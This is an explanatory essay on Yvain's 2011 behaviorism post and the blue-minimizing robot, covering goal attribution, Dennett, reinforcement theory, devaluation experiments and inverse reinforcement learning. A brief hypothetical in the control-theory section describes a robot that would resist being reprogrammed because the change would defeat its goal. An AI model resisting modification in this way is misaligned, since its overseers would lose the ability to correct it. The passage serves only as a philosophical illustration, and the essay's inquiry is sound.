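# Yvain's "Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans" and the attribution of goals to people and AI systems

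## The 2011 post and the robot behind it

*Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans* is a 2011 essay by Yvain, an earlier pen name of Scott Alexander, who is better known for the blog Slate Star Codex. It appeared on LessWrong, a community blog and forum about reasoning that also hosted many of the early arguments about the risks of AI. Yvain argued that explaining people's behavior by their wants and feelings can stop us from asking what causes it, and that a human mind is more like a collection of learned behaviors than an agent with goals.

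He criticized folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behavior by beliefs, wants and feelings, as in "She went to the kitchen because she wanted coffee." He also criticized a more technical picture, borrowed from economics and popular on LessWrong, in which a mind has a utility function. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A utility-maximizer is a system that chooses whatever it expects to score highest on its utility function.

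Yvain looked for an alternative in behaviorism, the school of psychology that John Watson founded in the 1910s and B. F. Skinner led in the middle of the century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine's defining claims include that psychology is the science of behavior, not of mind, and that one can describe and explain behavior without mentioning mental events. The essay makes little sense without *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the thought experiment that Yvain published just before it.

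### The robot

A hypothetical robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its short program consists entirely of these steps. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around, and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue part of the scene, and moves on.

Anyone watching the robot would say that it exists to destroy blue things. They might guess that it is a surgical robot that burns away cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a Homeland Security weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms. Each guess is a goal attribution, which explains or predicts what a system does by describing it as pursuing some outcome. Yvain then adds a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the robot's source code and learns about the robot only by watching it act, so it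 would probably conclude the same about itself.

Now the robot enters a room where a gray projector projects a hologram of a blue object. The camera passes over the projector, registers gray, and nothing happens. When the camera reaches the hologram, it registers blue, and the laser fires through the hologram. Yvain sends the robot in several times with the same result. He then has someone teach the side module what a hologram projector is and how it works, but the result doesn't change, because nothing in the program connects the module's knowledge to the laser.

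Suppose the robot visits the room with the hologram ten times. Its program fires at the hologram on every visit, and the room holds as much blue after the tenth shot as before the first. A robot that aimed to minimize blue and understood projectors would destroy the projector on the first visit and have nothing to shoot at on the other nine. If every blue object were solid, the two robots would fire the same shots, so only a case like the hologram distinguishes them.

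The color-inverting lens works the same way. Yvain puts it over the robot's camera so that blue registers as yellow and yellow as blue. The robot does nothing to stop him unless he is wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. A robot that aimed to minimize blue would have had a reason to protect its camera, or at least to correct for the lens. The clever side module would notice that something had gone wrong, and if it had come to believe in a holy quest against blue, it might feel ashamed and wonder why it had lost its willpower.

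Yvain then jokingly sends the robot to a series of advisers, most of them LessWrong regulars. One tells it that robots only pretend to care about blue, to impress potential allies. The economist Robin Hanson says it contains several agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who should strike a deal. Anna Salamon tells it that it needs better techniques for sticking to its goals. Yvain grants that each explanation is partly right. But he thinks the observers had already made the basic mistake when they called the robot a blue-minimizer, which attributed a goal to it and made its failures to pursue that goal seem to need explaining.

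The natural repair is a more careful goal, such as minimizing whatever the robot's current visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. Yvain calls this "overfitting", a term from statistics for fitting a curve so closely to the data that it captures the accidents of those particular points. Each clause in the improved utility function comes from a failure that someone has already seen. The hologram clause doesn't help an observer predict what the robot will do in front of a mirror or under a blue lamp, and each new surprise will need a new clause. With enough clauses, some utility function can be made to fit any behavior. The robot's program is shorter than this utility function and covers the mirror and the lamp without changes.

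Yvain argues that the goal was real but belonged to Homeland Security, which wanted to stop terrorists and wrote code that would do so in the conditions it foresaw. The purpose was lost once the agency turned it into code. He calls attributing the goal to the robot a "confusion of levels". The robot is a behavior-executor, his term for a system that runs its learned or programmed responses without representing a goal.

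This answer is somewhat strained because it depends on the designers having goals in a sense that the robot does not, and Yvain went on to suggest that people are behavior-executors too. If they are, then Homeland Security's goal has to be analyzed in the same way as the robot's, and it is no longer obvious what got lost.

Wei Dai, a commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, raised a different difficulty. He suggested replacing the robot with a simple machine that does choose actions by their consequences. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change color when shot, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This machine behaves just like Yvain's robot. It would also fire at the hologram ten times out of ten, because its model doesn't include projectors and it can't learn about them. The hologram room therefore shows only that the robot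 is not a competent minimizer of blue. Readers have to look inside the robot to learn that it has no goal at all, and they can do that only because Yvain gives its program in his first paragraph.

### From the robot to people

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* ends with a plan for a sequence of posts, starting with behaviorism as one of the earliest theories to treat people as behavior-executors. The behaviorism essay carries out that first step. An old index of the sequence, the LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*, lists sixteen posts but omits the essay, going straight from the robot to the basics of animal reinforcement. Later writers have also linked to the robot post more often. LessWrong's record of incoming links shows about fifty for it and seven for the behaviorism essay.

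Yvain begins with history because he thinks behaviorism has been judged unfairly. Watson worked decades before the first computer, when nobody had a mechanical account of how anything could process information. People compared the brain to the machines of their time, which were made of gears and levers and plainly had no mental states. Watson concluded that mental states played no part in human behavior either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more methodological reason for his position: mental states are private and science has to be public, so they are not proper objects of empirical study. Skinner's subtler "radical behaviorism" accepted that people have an inner life and set out to explain it.

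Yvain admits that behaviorism is hard to define and offers a modest version, a methodology that does not treat mental phenomena as a useful fundamental level of explanation. His example is Wanda, who runs away from a wasp. He thinks it is less useful to say that she ran because she felt scared than to point to her history with wasps. If Wanda objects that she did run because she was scared, her opinion should not count for much, because she has privileged access to one output of the process that generates her behavior but not to the process itself. She is in the same position as the robot's side module, which detects the laser firing and makes up a story about a quest.

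Yvain writes that Wanda's previous encounters with wasps "have been negatively reinforced", apparently meaning that they went badly, but this misuses the term. Reinforcement, whether positive or negative, strengthens a behavior through its consequences. Skinner, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), defines negative reinforcers as things whose removal makes a response more likely, such as a loud noise or an electric shock. Presenting one is punishment. Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments*, a textbook chapter, calls negative reinforcement psychology's most misunderstood concept and warns students not to confuse it with punishment. Read strictly, Yvain's sentence means that Wanda has learned to seek out wasps. It would be correct to say that stings punished her for staying near wasps, and that getting away from them negatively reinforced running.

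Yvain's argument survives the correction, but the corrected sentence is harder to write without mentioning feelings. If Wanda runs before the wasp touches her, running removes the sight and sound of the wasp, not a sting, and the obvious reason that is a relief is that the wasp frightened her. A behaviorist would answer that the buzzing has become unpleasant because it was paired with stings in the past. That is a good answer, but it is longer and more technical than Yvain's sentence suggests.

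He next compares the behaviorists to people playing Rationalist Taboo, a LessWrong exercise in which players must say what they mean without using a chosen word. The behaviorists gave up "want", "feel", "hope" and "decide" for half a century. The ban was meant to block answers such as "she just acts that way because she has an overly emotional personality", which sound like explanations but add nothing to a description of the behavior. Nobody accepts that it snows in winter because snow prefers the cold. Yvain thinks that "he stayed in because he didn't want to go out" often explains no more, and that we accept it only because the subject is human.

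Skinner's own examples are harsher than Yvain's. In *Science and Human Behavior* he describes a writer whose manuscripts are all rejected and who reports that he "can't write another word". The writer may insist that he still wants to write, but Skinner attributes his silence to extinction, the weakening of a behavior that is no longer reinforced. Skinner also dismisses therapists' talk of restoring a patient's morale or sense of achievement. He calls these "explanatory fictions" and says the therapist is actually reinforcing particular actions.

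The post's title comes from an old joke that behaviorism is the theory that one shouldn't anthropomorphize people. Yvain replies that the joke, though meant as a jab, touches on something important. He does not name its author. People usually credit it to Sidney Morgenbesser, a Columbia philosopher who published little and was famous for his wisecracks. He supposedly put it to Skinner as a question, but the evidence is anecdotal, and at least one LessWrong reader doubted that the exchange happened.

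Skinner counted thoughts as "mental behavior", and Yvain argues that this was not cheating. Someone who says "I thought about it and decided I didn't want to go to dinner" is using the thought to explain why they stayed home. Skinner would instead treat the thought as a second behavior to explain, along with staying home.

By the 1950s experimenters could measure mental processes more directly, and the ban was no longer needed. Yvain says behaviorism became obsolete as a philosophy, but its findings survived as reinforcement learning. He wants to recover the idea behind them, which Skinner called selection by consequences. Evolution can shape claws and eyes, but it is too slow and coarse to shape most behavior. Reinforcement does the same job within a single lifetime, as behaviors that are rewarded spread and the others die out. *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984) adds a third process,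 the evolution of cultures, which works through effects on the group. It also notes that behavior produced by natural selection worked well only under conditions like those that had selected it. This limit closely fits the robot, whose designers had not foreseen the hologram room.

Yvain then reaches the conclusion that people quote: "minds are behavior-executors and not utility-maximizers". In his view, the mind is "not an agent" but an ecosystem of physical and mental behaviors that compete and mutate. He models the claim on a saying from evolutionary psychology, that organisms are adaptation-executors and not fitness-maximizers. An animal acts on traits that helped its ancestors leave descendants, rather than calculating how to leave the most descendants. It keeps acting on those traits even after they stop working, as people still crave sugar now that it is plentiful.

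The analogy is good, but it has a gap, because how a behavior came about does not determine what kind of behavior it is. Evolution does not plan, but selection can favor planning, and it has produced animals that plan at least some of the time. Reinforcement could likewise strengthen the habit of picturing several outcomes and choosing the best. A mind with that habit would be a product of selection by consequences and also, in some part of its life, something close to a maximizer.

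### What follows from what

Yvain makes three claims without separating them, though they need different evidence. The first is that mental words can stop inquiry, which concerns people's habits of explanation. The second is that mental phenomena are not the fundamental level of explanation. The third is that minds do not maximize utility, which concerns how minds are built.

The danger of explaining behavior with mental words implies nothing about whether a system maximizes anything. A chess program might score the positions it can reach and play the move with the highest expected score. If someone asks why it gave up a knight and is told that it wanted to win, the answer is nearly worthless, and anyone satisfied with it would never find out about the search or the scoring rule. The word "wanted" has stopped inquiry, but the program is still a maximizer by construction. Pointing out that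 wanting is not the fundamental level doesn't change this, since the program maximizes even though its fundamental level is code and circuits, with no wants in it.

Showing that minds do not maximize requires evidence like that from the hologram room, where the circumstances are changed to see whether the behavior changes so as to reach the same outcome. The essay contains no such evidence about people. Yvain says only that behaviorism "holds out the prospect" of explaining human behavior along the lines of the robot, and he later proposed tests for when a preference is real. He also designed the robot so that its clever module has no connection to its laser. Most of the dispute is over whether human deliberation is cut off from action in the same way, though people who learn that they are shooting at a hologram generally stop.

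One reader, commenting under *Behaviorism*, accepted that the behavior-executor model is more accurate but still saw a use for attributing goals. Suppose a friend is driving north to a grocery store, but the only store is to the south. Someone who models him purely as a set of behaviors might help him drive north. To see that he is making a mistake, and to help him in a way he will thank you for, you have to identify what he is trying to get.

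In the same comments, Yvain wrote that he was not so committed to ignoring mental events and that most of the sequence would be about them. He wanted to keep reinforcement learning. He brought up behaviorism mainly because he planned to cite Skinner often and did not want readers to dismiss the ideas for that reason.

### Caplan's objection

Reinforcement has its own problem, which the economist Bryan Caplan described some months before Yvain's post in *Behaviorism Works Because It's False* (2010; the reader comments on the original copy at Econlib date from December 2010). Caplan agrees that rewards and punishments work, but asks how the behaviorist knows which is which. If a child stops crying at night once the parents stop coming, that is because children like attention. A carrot is a reward and a stick a punishment only if the subject likes carrots and dislikes pain. The right timing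 also depends on the subject. The trainer of a rat or a toddler makes the consequence immediate, while a regulator can fine a banker a year after the offense and expect the banker to see the connection. Caplan concludes that behaviorists rely throughout on common-sense assumptions about what their subjects like and believe, and that their methods work because those assumptions are true.

He credits the idea to the psychologist Edwin Locke, who argued that the theory was circular. It says that reinforcers make a behavior more likely, but it defines a reinforcer as something that makes a behavior more likely. If that is all the theory contains, then explaining an action with "because it was reinforced" ends inquiry just as much as "because she wanted to" does.

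Skinner had already addressed part of this. He wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* that the only way to find out whether an event is reinforcing is to test it directly, by measuring how often the animal does something, making the event depend on its doing so, and measuring again. He granted that people often guess right without a test, and explained the guessing as a "crude survey" in which we assume that what reinforces us also reinforces others, and succeed when they are similar to us. On this view, we use common sense to form hypotheses and experiments to test them. Several of Caplan's readers made the same reply, and one added that experiments also establish how long a delay the subject can tolerate. Skinner did concede to Locke's side that, although sorting events by their effects is not circular, it would be circular to then claim that an event strengthens a behavior *because* it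 is reinforcing.

That concession seems to weaken Yvain's account of Wanda, which relies on the word "because". The best answer comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. He imagines a scientist from Mars, who has never felt a need or a pleasure, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists the effects of a right turn: the rat twists its body to the right, comes nearer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, enters a box with knots in the wood, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. He varies these one at a time. Only the seeds make any difference, and how much they matter depends mostly on how long ago the rat last ate.

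So far the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. He breaks the circle by trying the seeds on other behaviors, and finds that they also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. Then he tries other reinforcers and finds that each of them also works on whatever the animal is able to learn. Meehl calls this generalization the Weak Law of Effect. A single stimulus that strengthened one learnable response but failed with another would count against it. Meehl himself mentions an awkward case, a hungry cat that nobody could train to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, and argues that the cat eats the liver before it can learn to carry it. Given the law, "the rat learned this because seeds followed" explains as much as "the door keeps closing because it has a spring on it". Neither explanation goes deep, but they aren't empty, because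 both could turn out to be wrong.

Meehl's answer resolves the circularity and so refutes the claim that nobody could identify a reward without a prior notion of liking. It is less help in explaining the banker's behavior. A fine that arrives a year late deters the banker because the banker can read the letter and remembers the trade. A behaviorist can promise to explain the reading and remembering by earlier reinforcement, but that explanation would be enormously long, and nobody has written it out. The folk-psychological explanation takes one sentence and gives the right prediction.

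## Do people have goals? Replies, qualifications and experiments

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a reader named Richard raised a serious objection to Yvain's claim that the robot has no goal. He argued from control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity steady. He wrote that saying the robot has no real goal because we can read its program is like saying it has none because it consists of atoms.

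For Richard, a goal is whatever quantity a control system keeps at a set value. A thermostat set to 70 degrees compares its sensor's reading with 70 and turns on the heat when the reading is too low, which raises the next reading. Richard said that for the robot, the quantity is the number of blue objects, the set value is zero, and the laser removes the difference. In the hologram room, the robot meets something it can't correct. The same can happen to a thermostat. A candle next to the sensor will keep the heat off while the rest of the room gets cold, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the thermostat never regulated the temperature.

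Yvain answered by describing another robot that does have the goal of killing terrorists. It would do anything it could to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make automobiles, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue robot, by contrast, would let anyone rewrite its program. Yvain also considered the suggestion that the blue robot aims to minimize the blue it sees, and replied that a robot with that goal would shoot its own camera once and then sit still. But he granted that the blue robot does have goals on Richard's definition, and restated his thesis that those goals are not "context-independent and reflective".

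This is a much smaller claim, and it sets a strict standard for having a goal. A hungry dog that finds the gate shut will dig under the fence, so it changes its actions to reach the same outcome. But it won't resist a vet who is about to remove its appetite, because it doesn't know what the vet is doing. The dog has a goal, but resisting reprogramming also takes some understanding of oneself, which the dog lacks.

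Writing as Scott Alexander, Yvain came back to control theory in *Book Review* (2017), on *Behavior: The Control of Perception* by the engineer Will Powers. In 2011 he had found behaviorism more useful. Now he called its appeal "a mystery to me" and thought that Powers had improved on it. Rats will work for sugar water, for example, but eventually they tire of it and stop. Powers can say that the reward was never the sugar water itself but getting closer to a set level of it. (Behaviorists knew that satiety matters, but Meehl's Martian had to record it as a separate fact.)

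Alexander found Powers convincing on muscles and on keeping a safe distance from the car in front, but not on ideals. Suppose Lenin is a control system for communism. If someone hides his pen and paper, he should make up for the lost pamphlets with some other communist activity. But if he becomes a rock star instead, a defender of the theory can say that he was controlling for social status all along. Alexander thought this made the higher levels of the theory unfalsifiable. He had made the same complaint about the robot's ever-longer utility function.

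### The cookie and the astronaut

In a later post in the sequence, from July 2011, Yvain turned his idea of a stable goal into a set of tests for people. He imagines being on a diet, with a cookie in front of him and an urge to eat it. If someone replaces the cookie with a red button that teleports one from the store into his stomach, he has no urge to press it. He doesn't hesitate to press a green button that removes the urge, even though he will then eat fewer cookies. If someone takes the cookie and distracts him until he forgets about it, he isn't upset when he remembers. Yvain concludes that no part of his brain is trying to bring about a world in which he eats cookies. The sight of a cookie triggers the urge, much as the sight of blue triggers the robot's laser.

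Little Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, responds in the opposite way. He would press a button that made him an astronaut and avoid one that took away his wish to become one. If a distraction made him miss the applications to astronaut school, he would be angry later. Yvain says that consciously endorsed goals like Timmy's behave "to some degree" as genuine preferences, while the unconscious has only tendencies. He thinks bargaining with the unconscious makes no more sense than offering a tornado some empty villages to destroy. He doesn't think the conscious mind does very well either, since people who believe that helping others is the most important thing still give far less than half their income to charity.

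The cookie tests are less conclusive than they look. A phone app that delivers cookies is close to a red button, and plenty of dieters have used one. Cravings do sometimes lead people to new ways of satisfying them, which the robot never found. The green button tests whether someone approves of a desire, but a smoker who would gladly press it may still walk a mile in the rain for cigarettes. One commenter also doubted the anger test. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips wouldn't be angry when a supernova destroyed its factories, so our anger may only signal to other people which goals we endorse.

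### Useful fictions and real patterns

Yvain thinks we are right to predict people by their goals, treating them as utility-maximizers, as long as we expect this to fail sometimes. Working out what a brain will do from its parts is hopeless. In the same post he describes playing the strategy game *Civilization IV* against the computer. He has never seen the code and doubts he could follow it, but he assumes that the computer wants to win, so he knows it will attack an undefended city on the border and will build pikemen if he builds too many mounted units. He can also say with confidence that Barack Obama, then president, will not nuke Toronto tomorrow, without knowing anything about Obama's neurons.

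Readers recognized the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

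Yvain's forecasts follow this recipe, but Dennett draws nearly the opposite conclusion from their success. Yvain says that the *Civilization* program, like the heart and us, is really a behavior-executor, and that the goals are a simplification. Dennett holds that any system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behavior, since there is nothing more to having them. He knows that this could apply to everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. He excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose its desires to fit.

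Dennett defends the reality of these patterns by imagining Martians who can predict human behavior from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But Dennett says they have missed something objective unless they also see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They hear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing the boss to dinner, telling him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the Earthling did it.

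Dennett allows that a behaviorist such as Skinner could treat "he wants some ice cream" as shorthand for an unimaginably complex history of reinforcement. Even if that were true, the pattern would be just as real, and we would still know very little about the person's internal mechanisms.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. Dennett prints a frame of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some random specks. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white, and so on" with a list of the dots that break the rule takes far fewer, as long as there are few exceptions. Each exception adds about ten bits, the number needed to pick out one dot from 900. With enough exceptions, the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version, and the bars are no longer a pattern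 in the data. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody has found that description.

This lets us state Yvain's complaint about overfitting without denying that goals are real. "It minimizes blue" is a short description of the robot, but once the exceptions are added, it becomes longer than the robot's program. The robot is a poor model for people in this respect, because nobody can write down a person's program, and it would be enormous if they could, while "she wants to get home before the boss arrives" takes one line and predicts a great deal.

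*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers another defense of goals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all and only these behaviors. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. The blue robot acts in only one way, so it has no variety of behaviors for a goal to unify.

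A commenter on Yvain's post raised a different problem, which is that we attribute beliefs by the same method as goals. If people don't really have goals, their beliefs seem equally doubtful. It would then be hard to say what a reader has been doing while trying to find out the truth about the robot.

### Bob's two sentences

In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, another post in the sequence, Yvain tries to say what people have instead of a utility function. In his example, someone asks Bob for a fair punishment for a homeless man who steals $1,000, and Bob says ten years. Later, when he has forgotten the question, they ask about a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000, and he says five years. Bob's answers are stable, since he gives the same ones if asked again. But if he sees both answers together, he will probably say that he was prejudiced and give new ones in which the larger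 theft gets the longer sentence.

Some equation would fit Bob's original answers, perhaps with terms for the thief's wealth, Bob's last meal and how his local team is doing. Yvain is reluctant to call this equation a preference, because Bob would be horrified to see it and would have brain surgery to get rid of it. Yvain prefers to say that Bob has several tendencies: one to answer ten years in the first case, one to answer five in the second, and others toward fairness and consistency. When they conflict, Bob can revise the ones he endorses less. A tendency that survives this process is in reflective equilibrium, and Yvain says this is about as close to a preference as we are going to get, though Bob still won't automatically act on it.

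Some of the inconsistency may come from the questions. One reader pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting in front of a spreadsheet, which makes a longer sentence for the smaller theft easier to defend. Another reader asked why Yvain wrote "tendency" when philosophers usually speak of intuitions or considered judgments. Yvain replied that "intuition" implies a belief, and that he was avoiding words that imply beliefs because he was unsure about them, though he had no strong opinions on the matter.

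Little is left by this point of the slogan that minds are behavior-executors, though Yvain never withdrew it. The post about the cookie still says that we act as behavior-executors and are confused because we expect something else. But Bob changes his answer when he sees a contradiction. His reflection affects his behavior, at least when someone shows him the two numbers, whereas the thoughts of the robot's side module don't affect the robot's. Yvain has kept the claim that people lack a single consistent utility function, which is far easier to defend than the claim that they have no goals.

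### Spoiling the reward

Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong writer, wrote two posts that used neuroscience to ask whether humans want things at all: *Do Humans Want Things?* (August 2011) and *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (January 2012). The relevant experiments are older and resemble the hologram room. The experimenter changes the circumstances so that an action no longer leads to anything the subject wants, then watches whether the subject stops doing it.

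Adams and Dickinson devised the standard version, outcome devaluation, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes it step by step. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters make the food less appealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them sick with lithium chloride after they eat it. Finally the rats go back to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If it still delivered food, a rat could press, get a pellet it no longer wants, and learn on the spot to stop pressing.

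After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food than for food they still value. A simple account of reinforcement has trouble explaining this. In the nausea version, pressing the lever has always brought good food and never sickness, so a rat guided only by that history would press as much as before. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. De Wit and her co-authors call an action goal-directed when it depends on both kinds of knowledge.

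After extensive training, the rats keep pressing for the spoiled food. Experimenters call this a habit, and it is very close to what Yvain meant by behavior-execution. With practice, the same rat can shift from pursuing a goal to executing a behavior, so it makes little sense to classify rats as goal-pursuers or behavior-executors. Passing the test doesn't make a rat a utility-maximizer either, since it can stop working for food that makes it sick and still choose inconsistently among the foods it likes.

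People pass the test easily after moderate training. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Valentin and colleagues in which volunteers learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. The volunteers then ate one of the foods until they would take no more, and afterwards they performed the action that earned that food less often.

Producing habits in people has been much harder. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain fractal images, one group of 16 for a single day and another of 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. The one-day group pressed less for that snack afterward, but the three-day group kept pressing for it, as the overtrained rats had. The effect size was 0.78, large enough that a replication would in theory need only 16 people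 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

De Wit and colleagues suspected that small samples had inflated that figure. They used at least 24 people per group, which gave them about the same chance of detecting an effect half as large. They ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016 and did not find the effect in any of them. In the first, 74 Cambridge students avoided electric shocks to either wrist by pressing the foot pedal on the same side. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. Students with the longer training were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. A version with loud noises, a computer task with rewards and two attempts to repeat Tricomi's study gave the same result.

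The pedal experiment alone would not prove much. A third of the 99 trials called for no response, which leaves 66 presses in one sitting, whereas a smoker has practiced the habit for years. The failed repeats of Tricomi's study are more damaging because they used very similar training, and two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, later failed too.

Most participants in Pool's and Gera's studies did not adjust to the spoiled food after either one day or three, so the teams suggested that a single day might already have given them habits. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many participants still wanted the snack. They knew that nobody would make them eat it during the test, and they could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, and others may have pressed keys because there was nothing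 else to do. In each case, the experimenters would have mistaken goal-directed behavior for habit.

This sounds like Alexander's excuse for Lenin, in which any failure turns out to serve some other goal, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues could test it. They replaced the snacks with money and made one of the rewards cost participants money, so there was little reason to want it for later. Of the 107 students in the main analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The longer training made no difference, and far fewer people behaved as if by habit than in the earlier studies. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The team also reanalyzed Pool's and Gera's data and found that apparent habits in those studies also depended on how well the food had lost its appeal. They had predicted a single goal-directed group, while the best statistical fit had two groups,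 but most participants were clearly responding to the value of the reward.

People do still have habits. When experimenters force people to respond very quickly, they give well-practiced responses even after those responses have become wrong, but the same people respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberate control holds the habit back in ordinary tests. If so, a person in a hurry can behave like the robot and, given a little more time, correct the mistake.

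## Inferring utility functions from behavior

Yvain compared his blue robot with a goal-driven AI in *Secrets of the eliminati* (July 2011), a later post in the same sequence. People who don't believe in souls, he wrote, can either reduce mental states to smaller parts (reductionism) or stop talking about them (eliminativism). Reduction works for a utility-maximizing AI because its goals are lines of code in its program. The robot's program has no line that states a goal, and one appears only when an observer generalizes roughly from what the robot did in a few cases. Philosophers still disagree about which approach fits people.

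One reader thought Yvain had overstated the contrast. The robot's program compares a blue reading with a threshold and fires if the reading is higher, which looks at least a little like a goal. Another reader suggested a robot that behaves in much the same way without making any comparison. An amplifier sends the camera's blue signal straight to the laser, so brighter blue makes a stronger beam.

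Yvain's human example is about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Its supporters sometimes argue that anyone who would run out of a burning building must strongly dislike death, and so contradicts their own preferences by not signing up. Yvain replied that the argument works equally well in reverse, since someone who hasn't signed up must not mind death much, and so has no reason to run from the fire. Both versions assume that people have a utility function with a single term for death, which they use in every decision. He thought it more accurate to say that a fire triggers fleeing, while the thought of dying of old age doesn't trigger buying cryonics.

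A commenter answered that a single term can explain both choices once we include probabilities, effort and money. Suppose a longer life is worth 1,000 units. Running from the fire almost certainly secures it and takes perhaps 1 unit of effort. If cryonics has a 1% chance of working, it is worth 10 units, and someone who counts the fees as 50 units should refuse. Yvain's other example is harder to explain this way. A man who is sure there are no ghosts still hurries away from a creaky staircase at midnight, so a single number for his belief in ghosts would have to change between the Skeptics' meeting and the stairs.

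Another reader objected that eliminating preferences is fine for prediction but doesn't tell us what to do, or what utility function to give a "Friendly AI" (LessWrong's name at the time for a powerful AI that acts in humanity's interest). Yvain compared eliminativism to evolutionary psychology, which doesn't supply a utility function either but gives good reasons not to tell an AI to look for a moral law that all minds can find. He said an AI's designers need to know if people have no coherent preferences, because one common proposal was to have the AI find out what people prefer and do that. He assumed serious researchers already expected trouble but thought spelling out the difficulties would still help them.

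That seems right, but it may not rule out much. A commenter observed that "my left hand" is also an imperfect abstraction, since it sheds skin and has no exact boundary, yet an AI could still use the concept well.

### What the grid robot wants

Even when an agent's code contains a goal, it can be unclear what the agent wants. Wei Dai's grid robot has the goal of leaving as few blue cells as possible, but the world isn't a grid of cells with colors of their own, so he asked what the robot "actually wants". A surface can look blue in daylight and black under a red lamp, and the robot's utility function doesn't determine whether that surface counts as blue. Researchers call it an ontological crisis when an agent gets a better model of the world that doesn't contain the things its goals refer to.

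One reader replied that the robot wants whatever minimizes blue cells in its current model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. Another thought that the question only matters for people, who can answer it for themselves, perhaps by saying that they don't know and want to defer to a wiser version of themselves. A third pointed out that someone could program the robot to give the same answer and then keep shooting blue things.

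### Bad planning or strange wants

A commenter on *Secrets of the eliminati* posed a simpler version of the problem. Suppose you watch perfect players of Connect Four until you know what they would do in every position. Could you work out that they are trying to get four in a row? One reply was to try every possible goal, starting with the simplest, until one produced the observed play. Another commenter noted that the final positions would show that four in a row ends the game, but not whether it wins or loses.

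Both ideas appear in a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and tries to infer the reward function behind their behavior. A reward function is like a utility function but scores single steps. They drew on machine-learning theory and Hume's argument that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is", rather than on Yvain.

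They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner includes all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. It turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation, so p(R) = π. To make inferring R as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The observer still can't recover R, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

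Suppose that Ana is choosing between a jar of coffee for $4 and a similar one for $6. She normally buys the cheaper jar. When the other has a sticker reading "reduced from $9", she buys that one. Here are two readings of her policy:

- Ana wants to save money, so the $4 jar is always worth 1 to her and the $6 jar 0. Her planner picks the higher number unless it sees a sticker, which fools it into picking the lower one.
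- Ana likes bargains, so the $6 jar is worth 1 when it has a sticker and 0 when it doesn't, and the $4 jar is the reverse. Her planner always picks the higher number.

Both readings predict the same purchases, so watching Ana in more shops won't show which is right. But a helpful assistant shopping for her would ignore the stickers on the first reading and look for them on the second. Her purchases also fit a third reading, that she loves spending money and nearly always fails to choose what she wants, except when there is a sticker.

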